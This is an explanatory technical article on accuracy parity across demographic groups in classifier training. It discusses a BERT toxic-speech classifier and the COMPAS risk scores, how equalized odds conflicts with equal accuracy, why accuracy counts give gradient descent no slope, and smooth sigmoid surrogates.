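# Differentiable Surrogates for Equal Accuracy Across Groups in Classifier Training

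## Equal accuracy across groups and when to ask for it

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each case it receives, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" to a post. Developers usually train classifiers to be right as often as possible across all cases, which can make them much more accurate for some people than for others. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) built a toxic-speech classifier on the language model BERT and trained it on about 25,000 Twitter posts, with overall accuracy as the only goal. It was right on 90.4% of tweets by White authors and 84.5% of tweets by African American authors.

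The researchers had no record of who wrote each tweet, so they used dialect as a stand-in for race, which they admit is a weak one. Software predicted from the wording whether a tweet was in African American English or Standard American English. The gap was consistently six or seven points across three neural network designs, each trained from five random starting points.

Requiring equal accuracy for both groups is the obvious remedy, but whether it is the right one depends on the task. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

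### Scores, errors and training

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up classes and groups. A class is one of the labels a classifier predicts, such as toxic or not toxic. A group is a set of people, or of cases connected with them, that share a protected attribute such as dialect, sex or race.

Most classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, a toxicity classifier flags a tweet that scores 0.7 but not one that scores 0.4. Raising the threshold means flagging fewer tweets, both toxic and harmless.

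By convention, the "yes" class is called positive, even when a yes is bad for the person concerned. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the four possible outcomes. For a classifier that flags toxic tweets, a true positive (TP) is a toxic tweet that it flags, a false negative (FN) is a toxic tweet that it misses, a false positive (FP) is a harmless tweet that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless tweet that it leaves alone. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

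Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive. In the Twitter data, annotators had marked 96% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, against 75% of the tweets in Standard American English. A program that flagged every tweet as toxic would therefore be right 96% of the time for the first group and 75% of the time for the second. If the test tweets had the same mix, this program would exceed the trained classifier's accuracy of 84.5%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracies on each class, (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that flags everything gets all the toxic tweets right and all the harmless ones wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

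Training uses the classifier's scores, before any threshold. The usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is cross-entropy. It is the average, over all cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by computing, for every adjustable number in the classifier, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moving each number a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands of times. Lower cross-entropy generally goes with higher accuracy, but not always.

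### Accuracy parity and its other names

Accuracy parity is the requirement that the share of correct predictions be the same in every group. The accuracy difference measures how far a classifier falls short of it:

accuracy difference = P(ŷ = y | g = 1) − P(ŷ = y | g = 0)

Here y is the true label, ŷ the predicted label and g the group. The accuracy gap ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero under accuracy parity. Its sign depends on which group has higher accuracy, so reducing the gap means minimizing its absolute value or its square. For the tweet classifier, the gap is 5.9 percentage points.

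Equal accuracy has other names in the literature, including equality of accuracy, overall accuracy equality and accuracy equity. Published formulas for it are not always right. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) correctly describes overall accuracy equality in words, as similar prediction accuracy across groups, but its formula compares the groups separately within each true label. That is the formula for equalized odds, which requires the same true positive and false positive rates in every group and can conflict with equal accuracy.

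Equal accuracy across groups also differs from equal accuracy across classes. A classifier that gets 80% of toxic tweets and 80% of harmless tweets right is equally accurate on both classes, but it may still be far more accurate on one dialect than on the other. Balanced accuracy concerns only classes. The field's terminology can be confusing, since Gupta and colleagues describe their 2025 goal as "balanced accuracy across demographic groups", by which they mean accuracy parity. One can aim for both by computing balanced accuracy within each group and asking for the results to match, as their later work does.

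### When both errors cost the same

Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives the same weight. A group with 30 false positives and 10 false negatives has the same accuracy as an equally large group with 10 false positives and 30 false negatives. So accuracy parity makes sense as a target when both kinds of error matter equally to everyone involved. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of fairness criteria, recommends it for cases where both types of misclassification are equally undesirable, and *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that accuracy parity assumes a true negative is as desirable as a true positive.

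Few tasks fit that description neatly, but Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, argue that target-group detection does. The task is to identify which groups a post is about, whether or not the post is toxic, so that a later system can judge it in context or recommend it to the right readers. In their view, mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. They contrast this with predicting re-offending and with lending, where refusing credit to someone who would have repaid may do more social harm than approving a loan that goes bad.

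That argument is persuasive when the system confuses one group with another. It is weaker when the system misses a group altogether or flags a group unrelated to the post. The preprint asserts that these two errors are equally undesirable but measures neither harm. A few pages later it objects to false positives in particular, because wrongly flagged posts would spoil the training data for later toxicity models, but accuracy parity places no special limit on false positives.

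The tweet classifier fits the assumption even less well. A false positive takes down an author's harmless post, while a false negative leaves a toxic post in front of the people it attacks, so the two errors harm different people. Accuracy also barely reflects wrongful removals here, because only about 4% of the tweets in African American English are labeled "not toxic". If the classifier wrongly flagged all of them, its accuracy for that group would drop by at most about four points. If the concern is wrongful removal, the false positive rate is the number to compare across groups.

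Accuracy also measures only agreement with the annotators, so a classifier can be exactly as accurate for one group as for another even when the labels are biased. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the 96% and 75% figures suggest a serious risk that the annotators were biased against the dialect, but they leave correcting the labels outside the scope of their work.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores a criminal defendant's risk of re-offending from 1 to 10, and US courts use it in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the confusion matrix for each race. It counts scores of 5 or more, the "medium" and "high" bands,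 as predictions of re-offending. The base rates and accuracies below are calculated from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (arrested again, score 5–10) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives (arrested again, score 1–4) | 532 | 461 |
| False positives (no new arrest, score 5–10) | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives (no new arrest, score 1–4) | 990 | 1,139 |
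| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those scoring 5–10 who were arrested again | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The accuracy difference is 3.2 points, smaller than the one in the tweet classifier. The false positive rate for black defendants is nearly double the rate for white defendants, while the false negative rate is higher for white defendants. Here a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and a false negative can mean the release of someone who then commits a crime. An audit of accuracy alone would have found a modest gap and missed the disputed difference in error rates.

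The argument is hard to follow, partly because people on both sides used the word "accuracy" for different quantities. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted re-offending at roughly the same rate for both races, 63% for black and 59% for white defendants. Those figures are the share of flagged people who were arrested again (the last row of the table), and on that measure the score does slightly better for black defendants. On accuracy proper, the share of all decisions that are correct, it does slightly worse. The same article gives a "predictive accuracy" of 62.5% for white and 62.3% for black defendants. This third quantity is concordance, which measures how often the score puts a pair of defendants in the right order of risk. Northpointe's own validation study had also reported concordance by race, 69% for white and 67% for black defendants. Its phrase "accuracy equity" therefore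 needs checking wherever it appears, since equal ranking ability does not imply an equal share of correct decisions at a threshold.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued that the score was calibrated, so that among defendants with the same score the same fraction re-offended whatever their race, and that the uneven errors were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica replied that this was true but "not the whole story". A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score re-offend, but a defendant who will not re-offend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway. Among black defendants who did not re-offend, 805 of 1,795 got a high score.

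Even the rejoinder mixes up the two questions at one point. It describes 45% of black "higher risk defendants" as misclassified, but 45% is the share who scored high among black defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants who scored high, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the direction of the gap depends on the denominator.

Both calculations are correct, and no adjustment to the score could have satisfied everyone. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), by Alexandra Chouldechova, shows that when groups re-offend at different rates, a score free of predictive bias, in the sense used in psychological testing, produces unequal error rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result, which Smola and Smola (2026) summarise in *The Pokémon Theorem*: when base rates differ, no score can be calibrated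 within each group and have equal error rates across groups unless it predicts perfectly.

Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a classifier can pass every criterion on any finite checklist and still violate some other criterion. Accuracy parity is one such criterion, so meeting it never certifies that a classifier is fair. The theorem shows that some difference remains, but not that it matters to anybody, so someone still has to decide which differences do harm. *Bias in the Machine?*, a paper on AI ethics, similarly argues that both sides of the COMPAS dispute had technically defensible criteria but disagreed about which idea of fairness should govern decisions about people's liberty.

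Choosing the target too quickly causes practical problems. Lee and Sayer (2025), in *Exploring Equality*, trained a neural network on the COMPAS data with the GAP loss, which penalises differences between the groups' losses. They chose COMPAS as the right setting for this loss because accuracy was already similar across the two races while the kinds of error were not. That seems to make it the wrong setting, because the penalty compares one total per group, and many false positives in one group can offset many false negatives in the other, which is the pattern COMPAS already had. They report fairer-looking confusion matrices, but also that the method was "highly volatile" and took many trials to produce them.

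### Why equalized odds does not bring equal accuracy

Equalized odds would have detected the disparity in COMPAS, but it does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* incorrectly states, as a proposition, that a classifier satisfying equalized odds always has equal overall accuracy. A small invented example in the 2026 preprint by Gupta and colleagues refutes this claim.

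Of the 200 posts in the example, 100 target Group A and 20 target Group B, so the base rates are 50% and 10%. The classifier decides for every post whether it targets A and whether it targets B, so each group's accuracy is computed over all 200 posts. The first two columns of numbers describe a classifier that meets equalized odds, and the last two describe one that meets accuracy parity.

| | A, equalized odds | B, equalized odds | A, accuracy parity | B, accuracy parity |
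|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 16 | 77 | 15 |
| False negatives | 20 | 4 | 23 | 5 |
| False positives | 30 | 54 | 23 | 41 |
| True negatives | 70 | 126 | 77 | 139 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Identical error rates give an accuracy of 0.75 for one group and 0.71 for the other. A short derivation explains the gap. Write p for a group's base rate. A share p of its cases are positive, and the classifier gets a fraction TPR of those right. The remaining 1 − p are negative, and it gets a fraction 1 − FPR of those right. Adding the two gives

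accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

A group's accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracies on positives and negatives, weighted by each class's share of the group. Suppose a classifier is correct on 80% of positives and 70% of negatives in both groups. If 50% of Group A is positive, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75. If 10% of Group B is positive, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.71. Group B's accuracy is lower because it has a larger share of negatives, on which the classifier is less accurate.

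Now suppose equalized odds holds, so that TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's leaves

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − (1 − FPR))

In the example, the accuracy gap is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The gap is zero only when one of the factors is zero, so equalized odds and accuracy parity can hold together only when the base rates are equal or TPR = 1 − FPR.

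The second condition means that the classifier is equally accurate on both classes, since TPR is its accuracy on the positive class and 1 − FPR is its accuracy on the negative class. Its accuracy on a group then doesn't depend on the group's mix of positives and negatives.

In Theorem 1 of the preprint, Gupta and colleagues describe this second situation differently, stating that equalized odds and accuracy parity are jointly feasible only if the base rates are equal or "the model engages in random prediction". In Appendix A, they correctly show that when TPR + FPR = 1, both groups' accuracy equals TPR, but they mistakenly add that this is equivalent to random prediction. A classifier that guesses at random flags positives and negatives equally often, so its TPR equals its FPR.

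A useful classifier can have both equal accuracy and equal error rates across groups whose base rates differ. If its TPR is 0.8 and its FPR is 0.2 in every group, it is right 80% of the time whatever the base rate, because the two rates sum to one. Random guessing generally does not satisfy both criteria. A program that flags 30% of cases at random has TPR = FPR = 0.3, so it is right 50% of the time in Group A, where the base rate is 50%, and 66% of the time in Group B, where the base rate is 10%. Among random classifiers, only one that flags half of all cases satisfies both.

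Their Theorem 2 has the same gap. It concerns a measure built from differences in false positive and false negative rates, and it allows equal base rates as the only exception. This measure is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, so the classifier with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 is a counterexample to this theorem too.

The preprint's table nearly refutes the first claim. In the accuracy-parity half, Group A has a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.23, which sum to one, so the classifier is right 77% of the time. Group B's rates are nearly the same. If they were identical, both criteria would hold with base rates of 50% and 10%. Group A's accuracy also rises from 0.75 to 0.77 between the two halves, which requiring parity would not by itself cause. The second classifier is more accurate for both groups, so the comparison is little help in judging how much either criterion reduces accuracy.

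The conflict is common but milder than the theorem suggests. Within a single group, TPR = 1 − FPR is easy to reach, at least approximately, because TPR + FPR falls from 2 to 0 as the threshold rises from the lowest score to the highest, and so must pass 1. Reaching it in both groups with the same rates is much harder, because a score usually separates the classes better in one group than in the other. With the tweet data's base rates of 96% and 75%, the formula gives an accuracy difference of about two points between the groups for a classifier that meets equalized odds and is ten points more accurate on one class than on the other. Some practitioners may accept that.

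The same arithmetic is relevant to how similar the COMPAS accuracies really were. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica assembled its data that inflated the two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects the false positive rate, the false negative rate or overall accuracy. For all defendants together, the small change in accuracy follows from the formula, because COMPAS is about as accurate on people who re-offend (63%) as on people who do not (68%), so the base rate has little influence.

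Within each race, accuracy depends more on the mix of re-offenders and non-re-offenders. COMPAS correctly classifies 72% of black re-offenders but only 55% of black non-re-offenders. For white defendants, the figures are 52% and 77%. If the correction lowered both groups' base rates by the same nine points and left the error rates alone, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points for black defendants and rise by about 2 points for white defendants. The accuracy difference would grow from 3.2 points to nearly 7. A change in the mix of cases can therefore change the accuracy difference even if the classifier treats each kind of person as before.

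Unlike plain accuracy, balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, so two groups with the same TPR and FPR have equal balanced accuracy. In the equalized-odds half of the 200-post example, it is 0.75 for both groups. The conflict in Theorem 1 therefore applies only to plain accuracy. The experiments in the same preprint report balanced accuracy for each group. Equalized odds is sufficient to make balanced accuracy equal, but it is not necessary. In COMPAS, for example, balanced accuracy is 63.6% for black defendants and 64.4% for white defendants, although one group's false positive rate is nearly twice the other's.

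## Why gradient descent cannot use the accuracy difference

Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy both come from counting correct predictions, and a count gives gradient descent nothing to work with. To see why, write the accuracy of group g as an average of ones and zeros:

accuracy of g = (1 / n_g) × Σ 1{ŷᵢ = yᵢ}

The sum runs over the n_g cases in the group. The indicator function 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. The prediction is also an indicator, ŷᵢ = 1{sᵢ > t}, where sᵢ is the score of case i and t is the threshold.

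Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to each of the classifier's weights (its adjustable numbers). Suppose a tweet scores 0.7, the threshold is 0.5, and a tiny change to a weight moves the score to 0.7001. The classifier still flags the tweet, so its prediction is as right or wrong as before. When no tweet's score is exactly on the threshold, a small enough change to a weight leaves every prediction the same, so the slope of the accuracy is zero. If a score is exactly on the threshold, the smallest change can flip the prediction and make the accuracy jump by 1/n_g, so no slope exists there. The accuracy difference is one group's accuracy minus another's, so it has the same flat stretches and jumps.

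### Eight points and one threshold

In a small invented example, each case has a single feature x, and the classifier predicts "positive" if x is above a threshold t, its only trainable parameter. Groups A and B each have four cases, with x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. In group A, cases 1 and 2 are truly negative, and 3 and 4 are truly positive. In group B, cases 1 and 3 are truly negative, and 2 and 4 are truly positive.

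| Threshold t | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy difference | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 | 4/8 |
| from 1 to just under 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 6/8 |
| from 2 to just under 3 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 6/8 |
| from 3 to just under 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 6/8 |
| 4 or above | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 | 4/8 |

Suppose training starts at t = 2.7, where the classifier is right about everyone in A and half of B. Raising t to 3 would bring both groups to an accuracy of 3/4 and keep overall accuracy at 6/8. But the slope of the accuracy difference at 2.7 is zero. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size from t, so t stays at 2.7 however large the step size is and however long training runs.

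Suppose a developer adds the measured accuracy difference, multiplied by a large penalty weight, to the cross-entropy. The gradient of the accuracy difference is zero, so the gradient of the total is just the gradient of the cross-entropy. The classifier trains exactly as it would have without the penalty, even though the printed loss includes it at every step.

A neural network has millions of weights instead of one t, but its accuracy is still piecewise constant, because the space of possible weights splits into regions within which every training case keeps its predicted label. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), a software framework for fairness penalties, describes the threshold function as having a gradient of zero and a discontinuity at the cut-off. Gradient boosting has the same problem, because it builds a classifier out of many small decision trees and fits each new tree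 to the slope of the loss. *FairGBM* (2022), a fairness method for boosted trees, replaces the step function with a cross-entropy-based proxy because the step gives no useful gradient. With more than two labels, the classifier typically picks the label with the highest score. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) writes the resulting prediction rates as averages of indicator functions, then replaces those with soft versions for the same reason.

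Measured accuracy often changes at every training step, but only because the optimiser takes steps of finite size in a direction given by cross-entropy. These steps move some scores across the threshold. One could estimate a rough slope for accuracy by changing each weight by a finite amount and recounting the correct predictions. This works with one threshold, but the smaller standard version of BERT has about 110 million weights, so a single training step would take about 110 million recounts.

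### Is probability the obstacle?

Papers in this area often give a different reason. Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write in *Fairly Accurate*, the preprint behind the GAP loss, that most fairness measures are "probabilistic in nature, hence non-differentiable". Gupta and colleagues (2025) keep the word "probabilistic" and explain it as a ratio of numbers over the dataset. Lee and Sayer attribute the non-differentiability to sample sizes being integers.

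They are all right that the measure is unusable as a loss. The stated reasons don't hold up, though. Cross-entropy is also a total over a dataset divided by an integer, and it is made of probabilities, yet gradient descent handles it without trouble. (The 2022 preprint also gets the accuracy difference itself wrong. Its formula subtracts the accuracy on negatives from the accuracy on positives within a single group, which compares classes and not groups. The 2025 formula compares groups.)

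The confusion comes from the notation. P(ŷ = y | g = 1) can stand for three different quantities:

- the share of correct predictions in a particular dataset, using a hard threshold
- the chance that a hard-threshold classifier is right about a new case from an unlimited population
- the chance that a classifier is right when it draws its label at random from its own predicted probabilities

The share in a dataset is what the eight-point table shows, and it has no usable gradient. The other two usually do have one.

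### The slope in an unlimited population

The eight-point example can be made continuous by giving each group infinitely many cases, with x spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5. Each case takes the label its group had at the nearest whole number. Group A is then negative up to 2.5 and positive after that, while group B's label switches at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

At t = 2.7, the rule classifies 95% of A and 55% of B correctly. Raising t to 2.8 changes the rule's output for the cases between those values, which make up 2.5% of each group. In A these cases are all positive, so the rule now gets them wrong and accuracy falls to 92.5%, while in B they are all negative, so the rule now gets them right and accuracy rises to 57.5%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 35, a slope of −0.5 per unit of t. Gradient descent could follow that slope up to t = 3.5, where both groups reach 75%.

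In general, for a single threshold,

slope of accuracy with respect to t = f(t) × (1 − 2η(t))

where f(t) is the density of the group's cases at the threshold and η(t) is the share of those cases that are positive. For A at 2.7 this gives 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −0.25, and for B it gives +0.25. Cases far from the threshold don't appear in the formula at all.

The expected value of a discontinuous function can have a slope even though its estimate from a sample does not. Mathematicians in finance have long known this, because a digital option pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level, and traders need the slope of its expected value. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (Fries, 2018) gives the general result that the derivative of the expected value is the density at the threshold multiplied by an average over cases at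 the threshold. The average is of the product of how fast each case moves across the threshold and how much the crossing is worth. The paper also points out that a simulated estimate is a finite sum of discontinuous functions and so is not differentiable.

This is also why the usual method of computing a slope for each training case and averaging doesn't recover the population's slope. If we draw a million cases from the spread-out version of group A, then with probability one, none of them has x exactly equal to 2.7. Each case has a slope of zero, so the average is zero, not −0.25. The order of averaging and differentiating makes no difference for cross-entropy, but it changes the answer for a function with jumps.

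*Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) gives a simple example of the same mistake. A function equals x if ε, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below x, and equals 0 otherwise. Its average is x², so the true slope is 2x, but averaging the per-draw slopes gives only x. At x = 0.6, that is 0.6 instead of 1.2. The missing half comes from draws that cross the boundary as x changes. It can be added back in this example, but for the function in a 2025 method for integer programming, the paper finds no simple correction that scales to large problems.

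In principle, one can estimate the boundary's contribution from cases near the threshold. With 1,000 cases per group in the spread-out example, about 50 from each group fall between 2.6 and 2.8. In A these are all positive, the estimated density is 0.25, and the formula gives the correct slope of −0.25. But training usually runs on small batches. In a batch of 32 with 16 cases from each group, that window contains an average of 0.8 cases per group, and about 44% of the time it contains none from A. A window from 1.7 to 3.7 contains plenty of cases, but most are too far from 2.7 to be informative, and the estimated slope of the accuracy difference is −0.05 when the true slope is −0.5. Fries describes the same trade-off between noise and bias in option pricing, and eases it by using a wide window for the density and a narrow one for the average at the threshold.

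Song, Schwing and colleagues (2015) brought this idea to neural networks in *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization*. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected value of a discrete loss over a data distribution has a gradient. For each case, they compare the label with the highest score to the label that scores highest after a small multiple ε of each label's loss is added to its score. The gradient is the average difference between the score gradients of these two winners, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. With two possible labels and a loss of 0 or 1, the winners can differ only when the two labels' original scores are within ε of each other, so ε is the width of a window around the decision boundary.

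On a finite training set, ε cannot shrink to zero because the window would eventually be empty. The researchers note that with any fixed ε, the method amounts to gradient descent on a ramp loss, which slopes across the window where the count would jump. The ramp loss is therefore a surrogate, though it is closer to the count than cross-entropy is. They report better results than several baselines on action classification and object detection, especially with noisy labels. However, their target was average precision, which measures ranking quality, so these results aren't evidence that the approach closes differences in accuracy between groups.

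The population's slope also depends on the scores being continuous. *Automatic measurement of vowel duration via structured prediction* (2016), which applies an earlier linear version of the theorem to speech recordings, explicitly requires continuous inputs. COMPAS scores are whole numbers, so moving the cut-off from 4.2 to 4.8 changes no decision, even in an infinite population of defendants. Text is also discrete, but a neural network gives posts so many different scores that the steps are tiny.

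### Drawing the label at random

Now suppose the classifier has no threshold. It computes a probability h that the case is positive, then says "positive" with probability h, as if tossing a weighted coin. For a truly positive case the chance of being right is h, and for a negative case it is 1 − h. The group's expected accuracy is therefore

expected accuracy of g = (1 / n_g) × Σ [yᵢhᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)(1 − hᵢ)]

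This total is smooth. Raising hᵢ by 0.01 raises it by 0.01/n_g if the case is positive and lowers it by the same amount if the case is negative, wherever the case's score lies. For any sample size, the total is the exact expected accuracy of the coin-tossing classifier on those cases. Buyl and colleagues build their penalties this way, replacing the yes-or-no decision in each fairness statistic with the probability h. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) covers the general principle that the expected value of a discrete outcome is a sum of probabilities times values, and the gradient passes through the probabilities. The sum takes a lot of computation when there are very many possible outcomes, but here there are two.

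The expected accuracy of a probabilistic classifier is easy to differentiate. The combination of a hard threshold and a finite set of cases blocks gradient descent. If the scores are continuous, removing either one gives accuracy a usable gradient.

Almost nobody wants to deploy a classifier that draws its labels at random, because the same post could stay up on Monday and come down on Tuesday. Random labels are also less accurate. If a classifier correctly gives a case a 90% chance of being positive, always answering "positive" is right 90% of the time, but drawing the label with that probability is right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Buyl and colleagues mention the unwanted noise and the danger that real decisions will go back to a hard threshold anyway.

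The accuracy gap expected when decisions are drawn at random from the scores can be far from the gap when a threshold is applied. Suppose every case in both groups is truly positive, and the classifier gives 0.51 to everyone in A and 0.49 to everyone in B. Under random draws the expected accuracies are 51% and 49%, which looks nearly fair, but with a threshold of 0.5 they are 100% and 0%. Scores of 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B give a 40-point gap under random draws and none with the threshold, so a penalty would train the classifier to close a gap that it doesn't have when deployed. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in average probabilities can differ from the gap in hard decisions by almost 100 points, and that no constant rescaling fixes this. The proof is for rates of positive predictions, which equal accuracy when every case is positive. A steeper smooth curve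 centred on the threshold does much better, and it would also give the eight points a slope.

Even methods that promise exact fairness make the same substitution. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to a network that replaces each large batch of outputs with the closest batch that satisfies a fairness constraint. A constraint requiring equal rates of yes-or-no decisions would contain indicator functions, which make it neither convex nor differentiable, so they constrain the groups' average outputs instead. They call these constraints tractable proxies for the classical criteria. For a classifier, the guarantee covers the averages but not the decisions made by applying a threshold.

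### A kink at zero, and equal failure

Even with a smooth stand-in for the counts, two problems remain in the accuracy difference itself.

A loss needs the absolute value of the difference, which has a kink at zero, the value training aims for. The slope is 1 for positive differences and −1 for negative ones, however small the difference. Suppose the difference d is 0.03 and gradient descent can change it directly with a step size of 0.05. It goes to −0.02, then back to 0.03, and so on forever. Squaring the difference solves this because the slope of d² is 2d, which shrinks with d. The first step goes from 0.03 to 0.027, and later steps approach zero, but the small slope also means that training does little to reduce small differences. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses √(d² + ε²), which follows the absolute value closely but is rounded near zero. These problems are less serious than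 the step function, because the absolute value still has a useful slope on either side of the kink, and step sizes that shrink during training usually stop the oscillation.

The more important problem is that the accuracy difference does not measure how accurate the rule is. In the eight-point table it is zero in four rows out of five, and in two of those rows the rule misclassifies half of all cases. The reversed rule at t = 3, which predicts "positive" for x of 3 or less, gets only one case in four right in each group, and the difference is again zero. In the spread-out version, both accuracies fall together from 75% to 50% as t goes from 3.5 to 4.5. The difference has a slope of zero throughout, so gradient descent on it alone would not move t back toward 3.5.

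Lee and Sayer also warn that a model can satisfy a fairness measure without predicting well. Their example labels everybody negative and so has no false positives. This equalises false positive rates but doesn't generally equalise accuracy. On the COMPAS data, calling every defendant low-risk would be right for 48.6% of black defendants and 60.6% of white defendants. A fair coin would equalise accuracy, since it is right half the time in every group. For this reason, a fairness measure is normally added to an overall loss rather than used in place of one.

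### Searching for the exact answer

Because the count takes finitely many values, a computer can in principle search for the best one without gradient descent.

This is easy with a single threshold, because n cases sorted by score allow at most n + 1 different sets of predictions, and the eight-point example has only five. It gets harder as the number of weights grows. For 1,000 cases described by ten numbers each, a linear rule can produce about 5 × 10²³ different sets of yes-or-no predictions.

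Mixed-integer programming searches such spaces without listing every pattern. It gives each training case a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the classifier is right about that case, and linear constraints tie each variable to the classifier's weights. A group's accuracy is then the average of its variables, so a two-point limit on the accuracy difference becomes a pair of linear inequalities. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper limit on what any solution could achieve. It then fixes some variables to 0 or 1, solves again, and discards branches that cannot beat the best solution so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no classifier of that type does better on the data, which no surrogate can do.

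Exact search often doesn't finish. In the worst case, the work doubles with every added example, and for the 24,783 tweets in the toxic-speech data, the number of possible right-or-wrong patterns has more than 7,000 digits. Pruning removes most of them, but not reliably enough. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed-integer methods as targeting the original problem, but as computationally demanding and limited in their ability to scale to large datasets. It treats surrogate-based training as the dominant approach because ordinary gradient methods can handle it. Nobody has a practical exact method for a network the size of BERT.

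The weights that exactly maximise accuracy on a sample are also an imprecise estimate of the best weights. The maximum score estimator, a classic statistical method, maximises accuracy directly by choosing the weights of a linear rule that get the most signs correct. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) cites a 1990 result by Kim and Pollard that the error in these weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases. For most estimators, the error shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes eight times as much data here instead of four. *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* (2007) finds the same rate for locating the single point where two curves cross, which is what an accuracy-maximising threshold has to do. Intuitively, the rate is slow because only cases near the boundary help to locate it.

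This affects accuracy less than it affects the weights, because overall accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum and a slightly misplaced boundary hardly lowers it. The accuracy difference need not be flat there. In the spread-out example, it changes by five points for every 0.1 that t moves, while overall accuracy stays the same. A solver that eliminates the difference on the training data can therefore leave one on new cases.

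For large networks, the realistic choices are to train on a smooth surrogate or to use the hard count of correct predictions only outside the gradient, to set class weights, constraints or thresholds.

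## Replacing the count of correct predictions with a smooth function

Let s be how far a case lies above the threshold, with s negative for a case below it. The count jumps at s = 0, and a surrogate replaces it with a function φ(s) that rises gradually.

For accuracy, the curve has to reward correct predictions in both classes. Define the margin m of a case as s if the case is truly positive and −s if it is truly negative, so that m is above zero when the classifier is right and below zero when it is wrong. Soft accuracy is the average over a group of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, applied to the margins:

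soft accuracy of g = (1 / n_g) × Σ σ(k × mᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The developer chooses the sharpness k. If k = 1 and s is the log-odds of the positive class (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other class's), soft accuracy is the expected accuracy of the coin-tossing classifier. A larger k brings soft accuracy closer to the accuracy with a threshold. For the earlier groups of truly positive cases with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, soft accuracy at k = 100 is 98% and 2%, compared with true accuracies of 100% and 0%.

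Most research on fairness surrogates addresses demographic parity, the requirement that the share of positive predictions be the same in every group. Like accuracy, that share is an average of step functions, so findings about the shape of φ mostly carry over to accuracy, with m in place of s.

### The usual candidates

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares five functions from the literature, including the steep sigmoid it proposes. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) adds a smoothed step function to these. The table gives each function's value for cases far below, slightly above and far above the threshold.

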